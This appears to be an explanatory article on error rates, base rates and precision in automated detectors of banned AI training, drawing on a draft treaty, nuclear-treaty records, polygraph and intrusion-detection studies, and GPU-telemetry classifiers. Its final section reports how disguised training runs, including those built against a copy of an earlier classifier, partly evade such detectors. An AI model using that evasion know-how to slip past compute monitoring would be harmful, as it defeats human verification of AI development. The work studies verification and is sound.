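# Error rates and base rates in the automated detection of prohibited AI development

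## What an automated detector of banned AI development would have to decide

Automated detection of prohibited AI development uses software to find the few computing sites, among many lawful ones, where someone is building an AI system that a law or treaty forbids. Researchers and legislators have proposed such bans, but a ban does little good between governments that distrust each other if nobody can check compliance. Checking compliance raises a problem familiar from medical screening. When violations are rare, a detector that classifies nearly every site correctly can still raise most of its alarms at lawful sites, and an enforcer who acts on alarms alone will then mostly punish people who have broken no rule.

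### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the parameters by training, a computation that repeatedly adjusts them using large amounts of data. Pre-training builds general ability from scratch, while post-training modifies an existing model, for instance to make it better at programming. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips and often take place in the same buildings, so an enforcer who finds a large computing cluster learns very little about whether anyone there is breaking a rule against training.

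The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip often used for comparison, would need about 32 years of realistic use to perform 10^24 FLOP. Developers finish sooner by linking thousands of chips.

One concrete rule based on this measure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, is a full draft treaty that the United States and China would initially lead. The team would have preferred to limit what a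 model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose computation as "an available proxy". A developer can estimate the computation a run will use before it starts. Computation also depends on hardware that few companies can make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

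### The rule in the 2025 draft

The draft sorts training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run beforehand, hand over code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, the draft bans the run. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because developers could otherwise get a head start from existing models, many of which are larger than the new limit would allow.

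A second rule requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 would pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours, so a banned run at the largest sites could begin and end between two daily checks.

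These limits are below the amount of computation leading developers already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The drafters set the limits low partly to allow for better algorithms, citing an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that pace held, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what now takes 10^24. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much harder to detect because a few researchers with ordinary computers leave almost no physical trace.

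To apply the rule, a detector has to answer four questions about each site, meaning one monitored cluster or data centre. Are the chips training a model? How many operations has the run used in total, perhaps in instalments or across several buildings? Did it start from an older model, in which case the limit is ten times lower? Has the treaty's technical body authorised it? Authorisation matters because the draft allows exemptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and exempted runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP. An exempted run and a forbidden one could draw the same power and move the same data between chips, so a detector could tell them apart only by checking the record of approvals. Without access to that record, it would raise alarms against licence-holders.

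The detector would not have to determine intent because, under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual purpose. A violation here means AI development that the rule in force forbids.

### What exists and what is only proposed

The draft is not binding, and news coverage up to late November 2026 shows no binding ban on AI development and no international body with the power to verify one.

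Governments' actual agreements are much looser. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said that both wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding also concerns the use of AI in war, not the training of models. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons likewise concern the use of AI in war. They closed in November with a plan to keep talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding limits, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

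On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) lists them among the new sources of friction with Beijing. Such rules govern who may use a chip but don't limit what a permitted user may train.

So far, outright prohibition exists only in bills and essays. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill, introduced in September, that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The legal writers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on frontier development. But VOA quotes the US president as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

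Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says such will often appears only after a crisis or a near miss. It outlines a gradual route in which the two countries first track their own chips, then disclose large runs to each other, and then test verification methods together while they negotiate limits. This order would also let both sides measure a detector's mistakes before anyone's access to computing depended on them, an advantage the *Summary* does not dwell on.

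### What a detector could observe

An enforcer must find the chips and determine what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues rate methods for the first task by the size of cluster each could help reveal. The table gives their ratings for one country checking on another, along with the time a cluster of each size would need to pass the 10^24 limit. "Partial" means they call a method somewhat useful but not to be relied on, and a dash means they give no rating for that size.

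| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
| Chip sales and supply records | high | high | high | high | high |
| Satellite and aerial images | high | high | partial | – | – |
| Electricity use | high | high | – | – | – |
| Physical inspection | high | high | high | high | partial |
| Interviews and human intelligence | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
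| Whistleblowers | high | high | high | high | high |

Smaller clusters are harder to detect remotely. A site with 10,000 chips gives off heat and needs its own electrical substation, while one with a hundred fits in an ordinary building. Below about a thousand chips, an enforcer depends on paperwork and on people willing to talk, and both are hard to use in software that is supposed to run continuously. The ratings are also based on the drafters' judgement, not on measured error rates.

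Even the strong signals have innocent explanations. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw as much power as a large data centre, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none hides a data centre. Each visit that found only a smelter would count as a false alarm, though a minor one.

The second job calls for telemetry, the readings that equipment produces as it runs. The draft lists power, heat and network traffic measured from outside the chips, monitoring mechanisms built into the chips, cameras, and operators' declarations of their workloads, which inspectors could check by rerunning some of the workloads. Network traffic is a promising signal because training with 2025 algorithms needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does. An enforcer could also fit slow cables that permit inference but make large-scale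 training impractical. According to the draft, readings taken from the perimeter of a building would supply only some clues, and reasonable assurance would require a combination of methods.

### What automation adds

In the draft, people make the important decisions. Inspectors approve each large run. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires the agreement of both the United States and China, and no country has to accept more than twenty a year. An automated detector would add an AI system before these steps or replace some of them with one. The system would continuously score every site from the records, images and telemetry, and raise an alarm whenever a score passed a set level, called the alarm threshold.

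An inspector who follows up a tip starts with a site that somebody had a reason to name. Continuous scoring also covers all the other sites, including thousands that nobody had any reason to doubt, and the system can misjudge any of them each time it computes a score.

Automation can also shorten the path from suspicion to penalty. The draft provides for chips with remote deactivation, so that the two leading governments could disable hardware whose use they cannot verify. If the detector's score triggered deactivation directly, a site could be shut down before anyone had looked at the evidence. Milder arrangements would send the alarm to an analyst or automatically request documents from the operator. Each response needs its own action threshold, the probability of a violation above which that response is justified. The threshold for requesting documents can be far lower than the threshold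 for a shutdown, let alone for the military strikes that the draft permits as a last resort.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the most sweeping version of such monitoring in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019). He argues that if, at some level of technology, civilisation were almost certain to be devastated by default, stabilising it would take greatly amplified powers of preventive policing and global governance. He imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone must wear, which would transmit encrypted audio and video and detect signs of forbidden activity so that the authorities could step in before the act. Each tag would cost about $140, according to a mailing-list post entitled *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*. Bostrom offers the tag as an extreme hypothetical, and he also considers narrower measures, such as monitoring the staff of certain biological laboratories.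 A detector that watches computing sites belongs with the narrower measures, since it covers thousands of facilities rather than billions of people. But like the tag, it would lead authorities to intervene early on the basis of an automated alert, so it matters in both cases how often the alerts are wrong.

### The four outcomes

An alarm is a detector's report that a site appears to be violating the ban. It is evidence, not a finding of guilt. There are four possible outcomes, because a site may or may not be in violation and the detector may or may not raise an alarm.

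| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **No alarm** | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

Sensitivity, which arms-control specialists call detection probability, is the share of violations that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share that do not. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, and it must be stated with a unit, such as per site per year. One percent per site per year sounds tolerable, but one percent per site per hour would trigger an alarm at nearly every innocent site within weeks. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more violators but also flags more innocent sites, and raising it does the reverse. A designer can choose the balance but usually cannot improve both sensitivity and the false-positive rate with the same data and software.

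Suppose that an authority monitors 10,000 sites, of which 5 commit a violation in a given year, with a detector whose sensitivity is 95% and whose false-positive rate is 1% per site-year. The base rate, the share of monitored cases that are violations, is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. A claim of "99% accuracy" would not show that a detector is useful here, because a device that never raised an alarm would be right about 9,995 of the 10,000 sites, an accuracy of 99.95%, and would miss every violator.

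Sensitivity describes only the guilty column of the table, and the false-positive rate describes only the innocent column. An official who receives an alarm needs to know the share of alarms that are true, which statisticians call precision. Precision comes from the top row, which combines guilty and innocent sites, so it depends on how many of each there were to begin with, and a laboratory test of the detector is not enough to determine it.

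## Counting the cases and working out what an alarm means

Someone has to decide what counts as one case before counting the guilty and innocent ones. That decision alone can change the number of false alarms by a factor of a hundred thousand.

### A rate needs a unit

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate that scores each site every five minutes produces 288 scores per site per day, so an innocent site triggers about 2.9 false alarms a day. Across the 10,000 sites of the running example, analysts would receive nearly 29,000 false alarms a day. If the 1% covers a whole site-year instead, an innocent site averages one false alarm a century and the analysts receive about 100 a year. Both detectors have the same advertised error rate, but the first produces 105,120 times as many false alarms, because there are 105,120 five-minute windows in a year. Without the unit, an inspector can't tell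 from a rate of "1%" how many false alarms to expect.

A designer cannot simply convert a false-alarm rate per five-minute window into a rate per site-year, because errors in different windows are usually not independent. If they were, achieving 1% per site-year would require a rate of about one in ten million per window. But a lawful job that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it at 12:05, so false alarms come in runs, and an analyst can merge each run into one episode. How much merging helps depends on the workloads and can be determined only by measuring over whole site-years.

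Computer security has already faced this problem. Intrusion detectors are programs that look for signs of hacking in network traffic or system logs. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) took a false-alarm rate of 0.37%, which is good by published standards. He applied it to packets, the small units of data that networks carry. An organisation receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would get about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check twelve alerts an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

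Erbacher also found researchers using the phrase "false alarm rate" for several incompatible quantities. In the running example, the same detector watching the same sites would have a false alarm rate of 1% if the phrase means the share of innocent sites that raise an alarm, about 95% if it means the share of alarms that are false, and 5% if it means the share of violations that raise no alarm. Some papers average the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which would give 3%, and others add them, which would give 6%.

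### What to count as one case

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls the choice of case the "unit of analysis problem". He asks how much data a detector must examine before it can detect an intrusion or, more importantly for him, before anyone can say that it has missed one. This choice matters for training runs because they last so long. By the figures in the 2025 draft treaty, a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 12 days to pass 10^24 FLOP, or about 3,500 five-minute windows. A detector with a sensitivity of only 1% per window would still raise about 35 alarms during the run. That would be a good result if the detector almost never raised alarms at innocent sites. If it also raised them in 1% of windows there, the 35 alarms would be no evidence of a prohibited run.

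The authority must also decide which physical unit to count as a case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes clusters, the computing equipment, from data centres, the facilities that host one or more clusters. A data centre with ten tenants, each with its own cluster, is one case if the authority counts data centres and ten if it counts clusters. If it counts data centres, a false alarm puts all ten tenants under suspicion. And if a developer spreads one run over several data centres, each may stay within the limit. Counting by developer would solve that problem, but only if the authority knows whose work each cluster is doing.

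For most purposes, it makes sense to state error rates per site-year, because a shutdown would apply to a site and an inspectorate has to plan its staff and visits by the year. The software can still compute scores much more often, and must do so to catch runs that last only hours. Where runs may span several sites, the authority should publish a separate count by developer.

The base rate and the false-positive rate must use the same unit. An analyst who combined a base rate of 0.05% per site-year with a false-positive rate of 1% per five-minute window would calculate a precision of about 4.5%. In reality, the system would raise 10.5 million false alarms a year, along with the alarms on four or five violators.

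### The treaty record

There is no recorded base rate for violations of a ban on AI development, because no such ban has been in force. The nearest substitute is the record of states that other governments or inspectors caught breaking treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The nuclear record is the most complete. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Board of Governors decides what to do about breaches. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) counts eight breaches that the agency's Director General reported to the Board. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote the paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

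| State | First reported | How the breach came to light | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections ordered by the Security Council after the Gulf War | Found non-compliance, referred to Security Council |
| Romania | 1992 | New government disclosed its predecessor's experiments | Informed Security Council only |
| North Korea | 1993 | Inspectors found inconsistencies in its first declaration | Found non-compliance, referred to Security Council |
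| Iran | 2003 | Public reports of undeclared facilities, then inspections | Found non-compliance in 2005, referred in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya disclosed its own programme | Informed Security Council only |
| South Korea | 2004 | South Korea disclosed its own experiments | Did not refer |
| Egypt | 2005 | IAEA review found inconsistencies in Egypt's information | Did not refer |
| Syria | 2008 | Information about a building that Israel had destroyed | Found non-compliance in 2011, referred to Security Council |

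The count could be eight or four, because only four of these cases went to the Security Council for action. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the Board's treatment of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt as inconsistent, so a tally of formal findings partly reflects political choices. In June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach again, for the first time in almost 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025). That adds a case only if one counts findings rather than states.

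The denominator is about 180 states. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) gives 134 with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, and 46 with only the agreement. Eight states out of 180 is 4.4%, and four is 2.2%. These shares cover decades, but the running example requires an annual figure. If the eight cases are spread over the three decades after 1991, new cases surfaced at a rate of eight in roughly 5,400 state-years, or 0.15% a year. Violations can last much longer than a year (Libya worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade). If the average breach lasted ten years, about 1.5% of states would have been in breach at any given time. The same eight cases therefore give figures from 0.15% to 4.4%, none of which includes violators who escaped notice.

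The table can't show how many states escaped detection, but its third column gives some reason for concern. Three states disclosed their own breaches, and three others were detected through a war, public reports or outside information. Only North Korea and Egypt were detected mainly through the agency's routine checks of their declarations. A state that kept quiet and attracted no outside attention could easily be missing from the table.

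According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of the 134 states with the protocol that gives it wider access. For the other 60, and for the 46 states without the protocol, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use. It had therefore reached no conclusion about undeclared activity in 106 states. The IAEA (2024) has since announced that it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for some states that still use an outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material.

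The chemical and biological records are thinner. Syria is the clearest case under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after investigators attributed chemical attacks to its air force. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that verification is hard to design because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. The best-documented secret programmes are those of the Soviet Union and Iraq. Whether Iraq's earlier work counts as a breach is debatable, because it did not ratify the convention until 1991. In 1985, a count of proven violators of the Biological Weapons Convention would have been zero, although a large Soviet programme was under way.

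By this count, there were ten or eleven cases under the three treaties in about half a century. Three features of a ban on AI development make it risky to apply the same figure there.

States are much larger units than computing sites. Suppose the world has 180 states and 10,000 sites, and 4 of the states each hide one forbidden project at one site. Then 2.2% of states are in violation but only 0.04% of sites, which is close to the running example's 0.05%. Using the figure for states as if it applied to sites would inflate the base rate more than fiftyfold.

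A secret site may also be missing from the list of monitored sites, in which case the detector never scores it and it has to be counted separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, estimates that outsiders can detect a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but notes that this figure comes from a single analysis and that it is very uncertain what a state could achieve by active concealment. Nobody can currently set a firm upper limit on the number of hidden sites, though comparing which sites independent detection channels find can give a rough estimate of how many they all missed.

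States may be more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement than on older treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the gains from cheating may appear very large and that states might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. If so, the record of older treaties understates how often states would cheat. However, most of the 10,000 sites would presumably belong to companies with lawful business to lose, and the treaty record contains no evidence about how often companies would cheat.

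### Intelligence estimates and expert judgement

Governments might fill the gap with secret intelligence. Heinonen observes that finding clandestine nuclear facilities usually requires intelligence capabilities the IAEA lacks, so the agency also considers information from member states. But nobody publishes how often such information turns out to be right. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, for use as weapons. NTI lists this as an allegation, and a United Nations inquiry at the time could not confirm it. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about banned weapons, and search teams later found no stockpiles.

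Even accurate intelligence is a poor basis for estimating a base rate. Agencies look hardest where they already suspect something, so their successes are weak evidence about the places they ignored. A government may also overstate a rival's cheating to win support for sanctions, or withhold what it knows to protect a source.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the use of the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen government employees for spies. The committee accepted that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening programme but argued that one can put rough bounds on it. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the real number of serious threats were ten times the number reported, the committee reasoned, the base rate in the security agencies would almost certainly remain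 far below 1%.

The method works well when known cases are a very small share of the population. It is of little use for nuclear treaties, where ten times the eight known cases is 80 states out of 180, and an upper bound of 44% rules out very little. It is more useful for computing sites. If the authority had caught five violators in a year among 10,000 sites, multiplying by ten would give an upper bound of 50, or 0.5%. The factor of ten is still a guess, and a panel of experts who all know the same few historical cases may agree and still be wrong.

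The committee also notes that the base rate depends on the offence, and that careless disclosure of secrets is probably far more common than espionage. Under the draft treaty, late paperwork for a permitted training run would probably be much more common than a secret run above 10^24 FLOP. An authority that counted both as violations could report a high base rate and fairly high precision even if nearly all its true alarms concerned paperwork. It should estimate a separate base rate for each kind of violation it intends to punish differently.

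Because each of these methods is weak, a designer should use a range instead of a single estimate. For the running example, a defensible range is 1 to 50 violators a year among 10,000 sites, or 0.01% to 0.5%. The upper end is ten times the example's figure of five. The designer should run every later calculation with both ends of the range. The Research Council did something similar when it published curves for a wide range of base rates, so that readers could apply their own assumptions.

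Each alarm should also come with the range. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on software that looks for forbidden use of AI in academic writing, recommends replacing a bare "AI detected" with a report that gives the prior assumptions, the evidence used and missing, and the resulting probability of a violation. Where violations are rare and the evidence is thin, it recommends answering "insufficient evidence" instead of guessing, because most guesses would be wrong and would harm innocent people.

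### From the base rate to the meaning of an alarm

With a base rate in hand, the rest is arithmetic. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. Among all monitored sites, the share that are violators and raise an alarm is *b* × *s*. The share that are innocent and raise an alarm is (1 − *b*) × *f*. An official who holds an alarm knows that the site belongs to one of these groups, and the odds that it is a violator are the size of the guilty group divided by the size of the innocent one:

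odds after the alarm = (*b* × *s*) ÷ ((1 − *b*) × *f*) = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [*s* ÷ *f*]

The first square bracket is the odds of a violation before any test. The second is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alarm multiplies those odds. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The probability of a violation is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

In the running example, 5 sites are violators and 9,995 are not, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 1,999. The likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. An alarm therefore raises the odds to 95 to 1,999, which is a probability of about 4.5%.

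Counting sites gives the same result. On average, the detector will raise alarms at 4.75 of the 5 violators and at about 100 of the 9,995 innocent sites. So 4.75 of roughly 105 alarms are true, or about one true alarm for every 21 false ones. An alarm is strong evidence, since it makes a violation about 90 times as probable as before. But that probability was very small to begin with, so an authority that shut down every flagged site would be wrong more than 95% of the time.

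Even perfect sensitivity, with the detector catching all five violators, would raise precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce false alarms to about 10 and raise precision to about 32%, so most alarms would still be false. For 90% precision, the authority could tolerate only about one false alarm for every nine true ones, or roughly half a false alarm a year from 9,995 innocent sites. That requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 19,000 per site-year.

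The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, keeping sensitivity at 95%. Each entry is the share of alarms that are true.

| Violators per 10,000 sites | Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4.5% | 32% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
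| 1,000 | 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

When violations are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how the base rate compares with the false-positive rate. If the two are about equal, roughly half the alarms are true. A tenfold error in the base rate distorts the precision estimate as much as a tenfold error in the false-positive rate, but engineers usually put far more work into the detector than into estimating the base rate. Over the recommended range of 1 to 50 violators, the example detector's precision is between 0.9% and 32%, and an alarm should be reported with both figures.

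A year without an alarm lowers the probability that a site is a violator from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 40,000. This is less informative than it appears, because the site was almost certainly innocent to begin with. The detector has only a 5% chance of missing any given violator, but with five violators, the chance that it misses at least one is about 23%.

### Two fields that met the problem earlier

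Axelsson worked through this arithmetic for intrusion detection. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log entries a day and two daily intrusions that each leave traces in ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile, for a base rate of 0.002%. A detector that caught both intrusions and flagged one innocent event in 100,000 would raise two true alarms and about one false alarm a day, a precision of about 66%. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, precision would drop to 58%. If the detector caught both intrusions but flagged one innocent event in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be about 2%.

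He concluded that such a system is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less by how well it recognises attacks. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills led him to think that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. In published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required, although a few of the best came close to his requirement. He acknowledged that his figures for the number of intrusions were assumptions, and he asked for future work to measure them.

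More than twenty years later, Erbacher found that false-alarm rates had improved at most tenfold, while the volume of data had grown more than tenfold.

The base rate of 0.05% is higher than Axelsson's 0.002% largely because it counts whole sites, so the difference doesn't show that monitoring computing sites is easier than the task he studied. If each of the five violators trains for 12 days, their runs occupy about 17,000 of the roughly one billion five-minute windows in a year across all sites. Counted by window, the base rate is 0.0016%, almost the same as Axelsson's.

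The pattern is not specific to computers. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (Hair, 2012) applied the same rule to the search for alien radio signals. With ten artificial signals among a million and an error rate of 0.1% in each direction, only about 1% of the signals an algorithm picked out would be artificial. That share rose to 92% when Hair lowered the error rate to one in a million.

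The polygraph review shows the choice a designer faces when a test cannot be improved. The National Research Council considered 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and noted that this was better than the evidence gave reason to expect. It then tried two alarm thresholds.

| Setting | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
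|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The strict setting classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The sensitive setting catches most of the spies but also flags almost a sixth of the loyal employees. The committee called this choice unacceptable and advised that, if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never by itself to action against an employee. It also noted that doctors seldom screen for very rare conditions, and that when they do, they have either a far more accurate test or a better follow-up test for those who test positive. The polygraph had neither, and a detector of AI violations would need at least one of them.

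### Whether suspicion solves the problem

A sceptic can fairly object that real inspectors use tips, odd purchases and operators' histories to decide which sites to check, rather than running a detector on 10,000 sites chosen without regard to guilt. Violations are much more common among sites that are already under suspicion.

The objection is correct as far as it goes, and the Research Council's own figures support it. The committee took a polygraph test of moderate accuracy that catches half of all liars. The test has a precision of 81% when used on criminal suspects who already have a 50% chance of guilt "on other grounds", but 0.4% when used to screen a workforce in which 1 person in 1,000 is guilty. Any fixed test gives about 1,000 times as many false alarms per true one in the second setting, because the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1.

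In the running example, suppose that customs records point to 100 sites whose owners bought chips through shell companies, and that four of the five violators are among these sites. The base rate on this list is 4%. If the detector examines only these sites, it will raise alarms at 3.8 violators and about one innocent site on average, so precision is about 80%. Reaching that precision without the list would take a very large improvement in the software. However, the list omits the fifth violator, so the detector still catches 95% of the violators it examines, but the programme as a whole catches only 76% of all violators.

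Shortening the list of people or sites to check does not by itself improve precision. The US Energy Department cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people should produce roughly a tenth as many false alarms, but it improves precision only if spies are more common among those still tested. Similarly, 100 computing sites chosen at random from 10,000 would have, on average, the same 0.05% base rate as the other 9,900.

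The larger danger is counting one piece of evidence twice. The 80% figure rests on the assumption that errors in the customs list and the detector are independent, so that an innocent site on the list is no more likely to raise a false alarm than one off it. Suppose the authority had compiled its list from sites with unusually high power use, and the detector also relies heavily on power use. An innocent site whose cooling system uses a lot of power could then end up on the list and trigger the detector for the same reason. If the false-positive rate for sites on the list were 20% instead of 1%, the detector would raise about 19 false alarms alongside its 3.8 true ones. Precision would be about 17%, but an analyst who still used the likelihood ratio of 95 would report 80%.

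The crudest version of the mistake is to use the same alarm twice, first to pick out suspects from all the sites and then as evidence against them. This multiplies the odds by 95 a second time and raises the probability from 4.5% to 82%, though nobody has learned anything new. A second test could justify such an increase, but only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first test's.

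Forensic scientists have argued for more than two decades over whether a DNA match counts for less when the police found the suspect by searching a database of a million people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) recounts the dispute. One side held that a large search creates more chances for coincidence, while the other held that the likelihood ratio is the same however the suspect was found. Pollanen argues that the answer depends on how many innocent matches the search produces. A full DNA profile matches so few strangers that a hit remains strong evidence, but a system that compares people on thousands of attributes produces more innocent matches, so a hit is weaker evidence.

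He gives an example that is relevant to designers of site detectors. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 attributes, an innocent person matches each with a probability of 0.5%, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. The probability of matching 15 particular attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system accepts *any* 15, so it would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. The same rule would flag about two innocent sites out of 10,000 each time it ran. An analyst looking at one of those sites might correctly calculate that its fifteen matches had almost no chance of occurring together, but that probability is irrelevant because the system would have flagged any other fifteen too.

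An authority can guard against both errors by recording, before it runs the detector, why it suspects a site and which data that suspicion rests on. If the detector uses the same data, the authority should measure the false-positive rate again among innocent sites that meet the same grounds for suspicion. If the authority had no reason to suspect the site before the alarm, the prior odds are those of the whole monitored population, however guilty the site looks once someone examines it.

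## How accurate the published detectors are

Besides a base rate, the calculation needs the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which the running example assumes are 95% and 1%. Three papers from 2026 report test results for detectors that try to recognise AI training by its physical effects, such as the power a chip draws. Their headline results lie between 96% and 99%, but each paper defines a case differently, and none reports a test on the everyday workload of a commercial data centre.

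### Readings from inside the chip

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's GPUs report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Software can collect these readings without slowing the GPU or seeing the operator's code or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine such readings, taken once a second, are enough to tell that a GPU is training a model. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would need a detector of this kind.

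The dataset contains recordings of 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to data-centre machines with up to eight GPUs. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees each sort a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote on the result. On runs held back from its development, it recognised 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

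The paper presents these as results for runs, but a footnote gives the unit as a 30-second window. A day has 2,880 windows, so at that rate a GPU doing only permitted work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day, and a site with 1,000 such GPUs about 88,000. Shortening the window to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy, so five-second windows would produce roughly six times as many false alarms.

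Those totals assume that errors fall evenly on all lawful work, which is unlikely. The classifier made no errors on new recordings of undisguised work similar to its training data. When the researchers withheld one workload from training and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. This suggests that mistakes cluster in unfamiliar programs, so a customer running an unusual but lawful program could trigger an alarm in window after window while other customers triggered none. The study leaves out several common kinds of work, including data processing, predictive analytics and inference services with many simultaneous users.

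Accuracy can fall further on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier trained on eight GPU models was more than 99% accurate on a ninth, but one trained on a single consumer GPU often had an error rate above 50% on data-centre chips.

Detection rates also fall when an operator tries to hide the training. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on 20 families of disguise, withholding each family in turn from the classifier's training data. It caught 95.2% of disguised training on average, excluding the hardest cases, in which the evader had a copy of an earlier classifier. It caught between 43% and 87% in those cases, and including them lowers the average to 92.2%. Once the classifier's training data included examples of a disguise, detection of that disguise rose to 100%.

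The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several GPUs. This is encouraging because a run above 10^24 FLOP needs many GPUs. But the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, half the size of the smallest cluster the draft treaty would regulate.

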